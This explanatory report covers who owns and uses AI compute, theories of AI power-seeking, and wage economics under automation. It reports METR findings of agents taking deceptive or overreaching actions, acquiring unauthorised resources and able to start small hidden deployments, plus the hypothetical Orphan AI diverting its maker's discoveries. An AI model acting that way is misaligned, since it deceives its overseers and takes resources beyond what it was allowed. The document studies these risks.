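# Who gains and who loses if AI systems gain control of large computing resources

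## What does it mean for AI systems to control computing resources, and who controls them now?

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, and it produces answers only while chips in a data centre multiply and add those numbers. Compute is the engineers' term for the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Whoever controls compute decides which AI systems run, how many copies of each run and what work they do.

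Who controls computing resources mattered mainly to the technology industry while AI could do only a small part of people's paid work. Companies are now spending as if it will matter to everyone. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit that tracks AI development, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. If AI systems one day do most of the work that people do now, whoever directs the compute will direct most of the economy. If much of that direction then passed from people to the AI systems themselves, the effects on income, wealth, political power and welfare would depend on what "control" means, because one company can own chips that another uses, and an AI system could come to decide what both companies do.

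### Measuring compute

A bare count of chips is of little use, since a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Researchers therefore convert every chip into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* starts from the largest number of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform each second. Epoch divides that number by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips:

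H100e = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Amazon built a campus of data centres in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the campus held roughly 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. The chip's speed gives a similar total. Each Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion operations per second, about 0.66 of an H100, so 700,000 of them come to about 460,000 H100e. A later Epoch AI summary puts the campus at about 700,000 H100e, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs.

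The H100e is based on chips' on-paper specifications. Chips also differ in memory, how fast they move data and how stable their software is, so two fleets with the same H100e can perform differently. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It is less accurate for running agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

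The gap comes mostly from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to a Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Blackwell chips made up half of peak computing power by mid-2026 but about 73% of the capacity to run agents. Epoch calculates that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, could provide eight times the agent capacity of an H200, a slightly improved H100. When Epoch checked this against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Even so, H100e probably understates how quickly the capacity for AI labour is growing.

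### One set of chips, several uses

A developer trains a model by running it over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its numbers, then runs the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. Both jobs consist largely of the same arithmetic, so an operator can move chips from one to the other or rent them out. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users in 2025, after using the larger part for research in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2026, the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second site.

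The number of AI agents that computers can serve per megawatt gives a rough idea of how large an AI workforce a single site could hold. The research firm Artificial Analysis measures this by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents on a computer system and finding how many agents it can serve at once at a speed users would accept. NVIDIA reported results with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, at 20 and 60 tokens (word fragments) per second for each agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports about 2,600 agents per megawatt on the H200 and 61,400 on the GB300.

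The computing equipment at New Carlisle had a power capacity of over 600 megawatts in late 2025, and Epoch AI regards the Trainium2 as similar in energy efficiency to Nvidia's H100 generation. At the H200's rate, the campus could therefore run about 1.6 million agents at once. The same power would support about 37 million on GB300 chips. These numbers are quite uncertain because Nvidia is reporting on its own hardware, and the Trainium2 may serve agents better or worse than its arithmetic efficiency suggests. Agents also do not yet match employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 report on a trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its staff.

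### Owning, using and deciding

At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the only user or by far the main one, since press reports widely describe the campus as built for it. Amazon's managers decided to build there and to install the company's own chips. Anthropic's managers decide how much of the capacity goes to research, to training the next model and to paying customers. Those customers decide what the running copies of Claude work on.

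Companies that use computing resources have different degrees of control over them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and records the revenue, but Epoch AI points out that a developer in this position may lack operational control, meaning it may be unable to move those chips to research when it wants to. Epoch estimates that these sales accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

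Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally and warns readers not to treat its figures as a record of legal or financial assets. Outside investors or a data-centre developer may co-own a site that Epoch lists under one technology company, and a company may have used chips it owns outright as collateral for debt.

Separating ownership, use and decision-making gives three possible cases, all of which New Carlisle can illustrate. In the first case, human-held compute, people and their organisations own and direct the campus, and AI systems do the work people give them. A copy of Claude may write software there without deciding anything about the chips it runs on.

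Delegating control to an AI system does not change who owns the computing resources. Suppose an AI system divides the chips between research and customers, plans the next expansion and negotiates for electricity, and managers approve its proposals because they no longer have the time or knowledge to check them. Amazon still owns the campus and its shareholders still receive the profits, but people no longer really make the decisions. Control is a matter of degree. Managers are in charge if they reject a third of the proposals, but hardly in charge if they could not explain any of them, even if their contracts give them the authority to decide.

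Compute is AI-held when AI systems direct the campus for their own ends. An AI system might have a legal right to own or lease the chips, or it might control the site in practice, running it as it pleased when nobody could or would switch it off. In the second case, Amazon might remain the legal owner while the AI system decided where the income went. From outside, this could look much like delegated control, because the ownership records would be identical and the two would differ in whose interests the decisions served.

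All three cases can exist at the same time in different parts of the world's compute, so the size of each part matters as much as whether it exists.

### Four things to distribute

Income is what someone receives over a period, such as the fees Anthropic pays Amazon each year or the wages of the engineers on site. Wealth is what someone owns at a given moment, such as the campus or shares in the company that owns it. A company can have a lot of one and little of the other. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, but owned hardly any of the chips it used in the years Epoch has covered.

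Political power is the ability to shape decisions that bind everyone, whether through votes, taxes, strikes, control of information or force. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. Money, health, safety and some say over one's own affairs all contribute to it. If some AI systems turn out to be digital minds, with experiences or interests that matter morally, their welfare counts too.

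These four often rise and fall together, but they can also change separately, as in an invented country of 100 people. At first each person earns $50,000 a year by working, for a total of $5 million. Then one of them comes to own a data centre whose AI systems do nearly all the work, and total income rises to $50 million. The owner receives $40.1 million, and the other 99 receive $100,000 each, mostly from payments that the owner agrees to fund.

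Everyone is now at least twice as rich, but the share of income that goes to the 99 has fallen from 99% to about 20%. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything), has risen from 0 to 0.79. Power may have changed even more than income. A general strike would once have stopped the economy, but now it would stop very little. The government used to depend on the 99 for nearly all its tax revenue and now gets most of it from one person. The 99 can buy twice as much, but they depend on someone who no longer needs them, so it is debatable whether they are better off overall.

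Political power could be distributed differently with the same incomes. If the 99 keep a vote that the owner must obey, they can tax the data centre and raise their own payments, so wealth stays concentrated but power does not. If an AI system replaces the owner, the incomes are again unchanged, with people as a group earning almost twice what they did before and four fifths of the country's income belonging to no human.

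### Who owns the compute today

The best public estimates of who owns AI computing power come from Epoch AI, which uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out how many AI chips the main designers have sold, then divides those chips among buyers. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Chinese companies together held just over 5%. Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of these come from the TPU chips Google designs for itself.

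The rest has various owners, of which Epoch AI thinks the most important are probably smaller cloud companies specialising in AI, such as CoreWeave. Some of the remainder is in "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, though companies rather than states appear to own most of that hardware.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million would have been in operation by then if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six. The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months. If the whole stock kept growing 2.6 times a year, as it did up to mid-2026, total sales would have passed 40 million H100e around the end of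 September. This is a projection from the total for the end of 2025, not an Epoch estimate.

These estimates are incomplete and uncertain. Epoch AI tracks five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft make for themselves in much smaller numbers. The 71% is a share of chips sold, including some not yet installed in a data centre. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, and the top of most of its intervals for chip sales is about twice the bottom. These problems seem too small to overturn the finding that a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute. The rise of eight percentage points in under two years is less certain, because the data cover the earlier period less fully.

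### Who uses it

Figures on chip ownership count rented chips under the company that rents them out. In September 2026, Epoch published separate estimates for the companies that use rented chips, covering five leading developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
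| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company, with some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mainly its own group's data centres |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. The rest serves smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, scientific work and other uses.

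The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, was nearly the same, at 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies chiefly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Reported spending suggests a lower figure, because Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo implies that Anthropic had around three quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how each parent company divides its chips between frontier research and other uses. A laboratory with a rich parent may get less compute than one would expect. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power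 is used* (2026) notes that Google rents out much of its compute or keeps it for other internal uses.

Most leading developers do not own the chips they depend on. The owner can decline to renew a contract or give priority to its own models, so a developer that rents chips controls them only for as long as the contract lasts. Developers that rent many chips also have leverage, because an owner with billions of dollars in idle chips needs customers.

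Use of compute may also concentrate faster than ownership. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. Epoch calls the exercise naive, and it assumes that chip production and financing could support such growth, but it shows that two companies could come to direct most of the world's compute without buying any of it.

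Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres lists owners and users separately. For Colossus 1, the owner is SpaceXAI and the user is Anthropic. The table does not record how many decisions people at these companies make themselves, so it cannot show how much control they have already delegated to AI systems. The listed owners are companies with human shareholders, directors and creditors, and people and their organisations legally own this compute. A future legislature might grant AI systems rights, but for now large-scale AI ownership of compute is hypothetical.

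## How could AI systems gain control of large computing resources?

An AI system might gain control of a data centre by seeking more computing capacity, or people might hand it control to save money and effort. Most of the theory is about the first possibility, and it developed from a thought experiment about a chess robot.

### Why a system might seek compute

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. In the version published the following year, Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explained why it would acquire resources. The robot needs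 computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so a harmless goal gives it a reason to acquire both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and wants an instrumental goal as a means. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some instrumental goals improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

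The argument that an AI system would try to acquire computing resources assumes that the system has a final goal concerning the future and can plan towards it. Bostrom adds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goal, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole goal of calculating the digits of pi. This premise, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, is meant to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise that it should not take over other people's data centres.

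The next premise is that more compute is useful even to a system with a modest goal, because it lets the system run faster and for longer, and keep backups of itself. A system whose goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use spare compute to keep checking the count, with smaller and smaller benefits. The final step is that a capable planner identifies compute as useful and tries to get it if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

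Bostrom had in mind mainly a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can gather resources with very little effort. He accepts that acquiring more may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks such technology or competes with others of similar power. Any AI system in the near future would be in that weaker position, since nearly every large stock of chips already belongs to a company that wants to keep it.

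### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Mathematicians can test part of this argument in a simplified world. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function assigns those rewards and so represents a goal. They defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

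power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R) over many reward functions

R is the reward for the agent's current state, and V is the largest total reward it can collect from there onwards, including R. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to each later step. Subtracting R removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an amount per step.

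Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. Right leads to a junction with three rooms, and the agent can enter any one of them and stay there. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average value of a single draw. The junction has a power of 0.75, the average value of the best of three draws.

Four different rewards can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes left only if shutdown has the highest reward, which happens in 6 of the 24 cases. It goes right in the other 18. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on swapping rewards between options in this way. When one set of options contains a copy of a smaller set, every assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set has a counterpart, with the rewards swapped, that favours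 the larger. At least as many assignments therefore favour the larger set as the smaller one. In environments with this structure, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open.

The theorem is weaker evidence about compute than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and real trained systems are rarely optimal. It also counts every reshuffled goal equally, although developers try to choose good goals rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

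Later researchers tried to bring the mathematics closer to real systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. The result depends on the agent having learned a goal.

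### Do trained models have goals of this kind?

A language model learns to continue text and then to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. This training does not guarantee that the model will plan everything around a single goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that many versions of the argument that AI systems would seek power assume agents that optimise goals, which may poorly describe the systems companies build.

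Thorstad's main objection applies even to agents that have goals. Money would help him with many of his aims, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that power is useful therefore does not show that an agent will pursue it, let alone how far the agent would go. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments do not show this.

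Defenders of the argument point to cases where training went wrong. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such examples come from very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

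A good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how an AI system will act during a long task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, examined models inside four leading AI companies in early 2026. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The agents seem to use whatever helps with their current task rather than stockpile chips for later.

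Training could affect whether AI systems seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that seeking power often earns rewards, so punishing it whenever trainers notice it could reward more discreet versions. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives to seek power by default. He takes seriously the possibility that developers could train this out, because they can actively select against power-seeking, whereas evolution often selected for it in humans.

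Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal for agents that maximise expected utility, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. If an agent must choose between more chips and a better relationship with the company that owns the chips, which option gives it more power depends on what it wants to do, so the general argument can't be used to predict which it will choose. But an option that would let the agent bring about almost any outcome serves almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

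Today's agents have no such chance, which may partly explain why METR has not seen them try. Tarsney also expects companies to build increasingly agentic systems, because a system that can carry out complex plans on its own can replace human labour. Commercial demand is thus pushing development towards the kind of system the argument assumes. It is unknown whether those systems will also have goals that are stable enough, and indifferent enough to people, for the rest of the argument to apply.

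### Companies hand over the decisions

A company can give an AI system control of compute even if the system is not trying to get it. Suppose a data-centre operator lets software schedule jobs because it leaves fewer chips idle than the staff did. Later, an agent forecasts demand and proposes how to divide the chips between research and customers. Managers check each proposal at first. If the proposals keep turning out better than their own ideas, checking takes time and sometimes introduces mistakes, so they read less closely. Eventually another AI system does the checking and the managers get a summary.

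Company law might not prevent AI systems from gaining this control. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan (2026) considers a firm whose tax advice software updates itself when the rules change. He argues that if the software surpassed human specialists, the directors could probably meet their duty of oversight by making sure it stayed better than people, perhaps just by confirming that it was up to date. Similarly, accountants are not expected to check a pocket calculator's results by hand. Some companies have already brought AI closer to senior decision-making. International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates, uses an AI system to observe its board.

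A specialist can check tax advice against the tax code, but no comparable test can show whether a developer should have used its chips for research or for customers, at least until years afterwards. Current evidence indicates that agents do better at work that is easy to check. METR found that agents did significant engineering work inside AI companies and, where progress was easy to verify, completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that called for strategic judgment. Agents therefore already do work like the early steps of the data-centre example, but they are bad at the sort of work needed to divide a company's chips among competing plans.

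Unforeseen events are the main obstacle to delegating all of a corporation's decisions to AI. Fagan observes that no corporation has eliminated managers' discretion, because some changes cannot be predicted or specified in advance. Boards that delegate decisions to AI must also keep some discretion to overrule it. That safeguard may be weak, since a board can keep the right to overrule for years without using it.

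AI systems that people put in charge of computing resources would control those resources for themselves if they began to pursue their own goals. Systems with different goals may all seek more computing power because it helps them achieve those goals, a tendency called instrumental convergence. This is a greater worry when a system already allocates the chips, because it can assign more of them to itself without breaking in, as an outside system would have to.

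### AI systems earn money and rent compute

An AI system could try to earn money to pay for its own computing, even if no company has put it in charge of anything. The economist Tyler Cowen has described agents that create other agents without human instruction. Fagan adds that, with a payment system and contracts that execute automatically, such an agent could collect fees, pay for its servers and invest in new abilities.

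His simplest example is a newsletter. Software gathers articles from the web, sorts them by topic, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. It can also sign up new readers and adjust its selection to what they read. If every record of who owned it disappeared, it could keep running.

The newsletter is a thought experiment, and a business of that kind needs very little compute. To run a larger one, agents would have to do the varied work of a whole company, which Epoch AI's office trial suggests they cannot yet do. The business would also have to make a lot of money. New Carlisle's capital costs are about $50,000 per H100e, so an AI-run business with an annual profit of $10 million could add 200 H100e a year, before paying for electricity.

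A business that relied on reinvesting ordinary profits would also have a shrinking share of the world's compute, because the total stock is growing by a factor of 2.6 each year. If it started with $1 million of chips, it would have to add another $1.6 million of them in the first year to keep its share constant at constant prices. Falling chip prices or outside investment would make this easier.

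Competition is a bigger obstacle than technology. If an AI system can run a profitable service, so can any company with access to the same model, and the price will tend to fall towards the cost of running it. In one of Fagan's examples, an AI system and the company that made it could exploit an opportunity equally well, because both would use the same code. An ownerless system has one advantage. Tax authorities cannot easily tax income when they cannot find whoever receives it, so an ownerless tax-filing service could undercut rivals that pay tax. That advantage might support many small businesses, but it seems unlikely to finance a gigawatt campus, where the landlord, electricity supplier and chip supplier would normally want to know who their customer was.

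### A company or trust holds the compute

A legal vehicle could give an AI system something close to ownership without making it a legal person. American law restricts the most obvious vehicle, the corporation. Delaware requires every board member to be a natural person (a human), and Fagan finds the same limit across American jurisdictions. One corporation may own another, but people manage the one at the top. In patent law, a federal appeals court similarly held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor.

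The rules for limited liability companies (LLCs), a more flexible form of business, may leave a gap. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern points out that a person could form an LLC, adopt an agreement that binds it to follow an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members. Under the model statute that American states can adopt, such a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Fagan reads this as a default that the company's own agreement might change. New York allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement. Fagan still considers it uncertain whether such a company would be legal after the grace period, and thinks existing law probably prohibits businesses without human managers.

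A trust would make the human role more visible. A trustee could hold chips and follow an AI system's advice on how to use them. Fagan expects automation to push company managers towards a similar role, protecting property more and making fewer business decisions. The trustee could stop following the advice at any time, so the AI system would have control only while the trustee cooperated.

AI systems might gain computing resources indirectly, through marriage. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, notes that marriage lets spouses inherit without a will and gives them joint property status, and argues that the law should not extend marriage to AI companions. If it did, a companion might inherit a wealthy spouse's shares in a data centre. Cheong also expects the manufacturer to keep the power to alter or terminate the companion, in which case the manufacturer could have more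 control over the inheritance than the companion.

Fagan asks who owns an autonomous AI system and the income it produces. His answer depends on whether anyone can trace the system to its maker. If someone can, he would apply accession, the rule that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to. For example, a newborn calf belongs to the owner of the cow.

Fagan gives the example of an invented company, Parent, Inc. It builds a program called Orphan AI to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI keeps some of its discoveries to itself, sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and makes a lot of money selling medical software based on them. Existing law would not let Orphan AI found the company. Fagan argues that even if the law changed, Parent should own Orphan, Inc. and everything it earned. Orphan AI did most of the later work,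 but it could have done none of it without Parent, and companies would invest less in such systems if they could not keep what the systems produced.

When nobody can trace an AI system to its maker, Fagan generally prefers first possession, under which property belongs to whoever takes control of it first. Courts have long applied this rule to wild animals. A system found on servers that only one firm uses would go to that firm, because it probably originated there. A system running on Amazon's cloud would go to the first person to gain decrypted access, not to Amazon, which does not control its code. If capturing a system cost more than the system was worth, governments or charities could pay a bounty.

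Fagan's rules are recommendations for extending property law. According to Fagan, nobody has yet litigated the ownership of an AI system that another system created without instructions. His rules would determine who owns the software, while the chips it runs on already have an owner. An untraceable system that pays its cloud bill therefore controls rented compute, with no legal right to it, until somebody captures the system or the provider closes its account.

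An AI system with legal personality would not need a human at the top. Proposals differ on whether AI systems should have property rights. Fagan doubts that legal personality would solve the tracing problem, since an AI system with full legal rights could still create untraceable AI systems and use them to hide its income.

### AI systems take compute without permission

An AI system that cannot buy compute or hold it legally might use it without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not sustain them against serious countermeasures. METR defines such a deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

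For the assessment, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. But a company could withdraw without any announcement, and could have its own non-public information removed from the public report. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but they describe only February and March 2026. METR expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months, so the limit it found may already be out of date.

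METR's account of overreach includes agents acquiring or using resources they were not meant to have. Taking extra resources to finish a task is very different from keeping control of a large number of chips. The people who run data centres can restrict access, remove drives or turn off the power. An AI system would have to stay hidden from them, win their support or make shutting it down too harmful.

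### How far each route could go

At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's operating compute was about 160,000 H100e, around a third of the capacity of the New Carlisle campus at the time. A single company could put far more than that under AI control if it began routinely delegating the management of its compute to AI systems. OpenAI, for example, used about 11% of the operating total.

Buying 1% would cost an AI system roughly $8 billion, based on the cost of New Carlisle. A legal vehicle doesn't supply chips, so how much computing the system could get through one depends on what it earns or what a human backer contributes. A rich enough backer could fund a large site, but could also keep much of the control over it. To take 1% without permission, the system would have to run about 200 megawatts of somebody else's equipment, far more than the small deployments METR considered plausible.

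Delegation can happen without anyone intending harm, since each manager who stops checking is only saving time. Earning can also start innocently, as when Parent, Inc. tells its program to make a profit. An owner's carelessness may leave a company ownerless, but Fagan worries more about people who want to avoid tax or liability. Unauthorised use requires a system to exceed its permissions, although it might do so only to finish an assigned task. Theft gives the owner of the missing chips a reason to investigate, and a hidden company gives the tax office one because revenue is missing. Delegation has no such victim at first, and the owners may be earning more than ever.

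## Why would income go to whoever controls the compute?

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that about 3% of the income American private businesses generate goes to the owners of computers, down from 4.3% around 2000. Workers and the owners of other capital, such as buildings and trucks, receive the rest. Whoever controlled most of the world's compute would receive most of the world's income only if compute did most of the work people do now.

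*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out mathematically what would happen to output and wages in that case. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

### Which work compute takes over

Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, by which he means that for every type of work, some finite amount of compute can do what a person does. He calls that amount α:

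work done = people + (compute ÷ α)

If replacing one accountant takes 10 H100-equivalents, α is 10 for accounting, and 5 accountants with 20 H100-equivalents do the work of 7 accountants. α is very high for work that compute could do only in huge amounts. Restrepo's example is therapy, where a system might need that much compute to make up for its lack of a human touch, but he doubts that patients would still insist on a person if the system were good enough. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

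Restrepo also assumes that the total stock of compute, Q, grows without limit. What happens to each type of work then depends on whether it is a bottleneck, meaning that output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work, or its price, does too. He suggests food, energy, logistics and science as likely bottlenecks. He calls all other work supplementary, including crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and possibly academic economics.

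Restrepo explains why specialisation doesn't protect essential human work from compute. In the standard theory of trade, each country gains by specialising in what it does relatively well, even if the other country is better at everything, so one might expect people to keep some of the bottlenecks. But suppose that people grow all the food while compute does everything else. As compute expands, the supply of everything except food increases, so food keeps getting more expensive. Eventually food costs more than the compute that could produce it, and farms start using compute. The same thing happens in every bottleneck, although people may go on working there alongside the machines. In supplementary work, the price may never rise far enough to make the switch worthwhile.

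### Why wages stop keeping up with output

Once compute is used in every bottleneck, it determines what labour is worth. An accountant who does the work of 10 H100-equivalents frees those 10 for other uses. Restrepo calls this number the accountant's compute-equivalent units (CEU). People who can do several kinds of work are most valuable in the kind that would take the most compute to do, so that kind sets their CEU.

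This makes it possible to add people and compute together in the same unit. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every resource doubles output. Total output Y is then:

Y = A × (Q + ΣCEU·H) + N

A is the output from one unit of compute. H is the number of people with a given skill, and the sum Σ covers every skill in which people work alongside AI. N is the output of people in supplementary work that compute has not taken over. N can't exceed what the compute needed to replace those people would produce elsewhere.

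In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output, which for people working alongside AI is A × CEU. If each H100-equivalent produces $10,000 of output a year, the accountant, whose work 10 of them could do, earns $100,000. An employer asked to pay more would use the compute instead, and one who offered less would lose the accountant to a competitor. People in the remaining supplementary work earn less than A × CEU, because compute would replace them if their pay rose that high.

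Suppose an economy has 100 such accountants and 1,000 H100-equivalents. The accountants are worth another 1,000 H100-equivalents, so output is $20 million and wages make up half of it. If the stock of compute grows to 99,000 H100-equivalents, output rises to $1 billion. The accountants still earn $10 million, but that is now 1% of output.

In general, the labour share can be no higher than

ΣCEU·H ÷ (Q + ΣCEU·H)

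where the sum now covers everyone who works. The top of this fraction stays the same while Q grows without limit, so the labour share tends to zero. Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI, so workers could lose nearly all their share of income without losing pay on average.

Wages can grow if compute also does scientific research. In an extension of the model, better technology multiplies the output of both compute and people, which raises the wage cap. How much it rises depends on β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, technology eventually improves by 5% a year and output grows by 15%. Production workers' wages would then rise by 5% a year, but their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

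### Smooth and jagged transitions

How wages move from today's level to the cap depends on whether the economy runs short of chips or of good software. For example, translators could either translate documents, which AI would need 2 H100-equivalents to do, or interpret live conversations, which it would need 10 to do.

If chips are scarce, the transition is smooth. Compute first takes over translating documents, which needs less compute than interpreting, and translators gradually move into interpreting. Their pay falls for a while and then recovers. It doesn't drop suddenly, because compute starts to be used for interpreting only when an interpreter costs as much as 10 H100-equivalents. Total wages in the economy rise throughout.

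If chips are plentiful but no software can interpret, the transition is jagged. Interpreters may become very well paid, perhaps earning $250,000 a year, because only people can do an essential job. Once the software works, businesses adopt it immediately. If compute costs $10,000 per H100-equivalent, interpreters' pay drops to $100,000. Restrepo finds that automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay in this kind of transition, because their skill is no longer scarce. Inequality could rise sharply while some groups earn these temporary premiums and others have lost theirs.

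Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), three economists who commented on the model in *Discussion*, expect a mixture of the two. They point out that tasks differ greatly in how much compute they need and in how quickly software for them improves. Automation could also be slow even where it is technically possible. They cite an analysis of computer vision that found employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

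### How quickly could the labour share fall?

Restrepo compares human and machine resources using estimates of how many operations a brain performs each second. The estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. At 10¹⁶ each, 8 billion people would perform a total of 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second.

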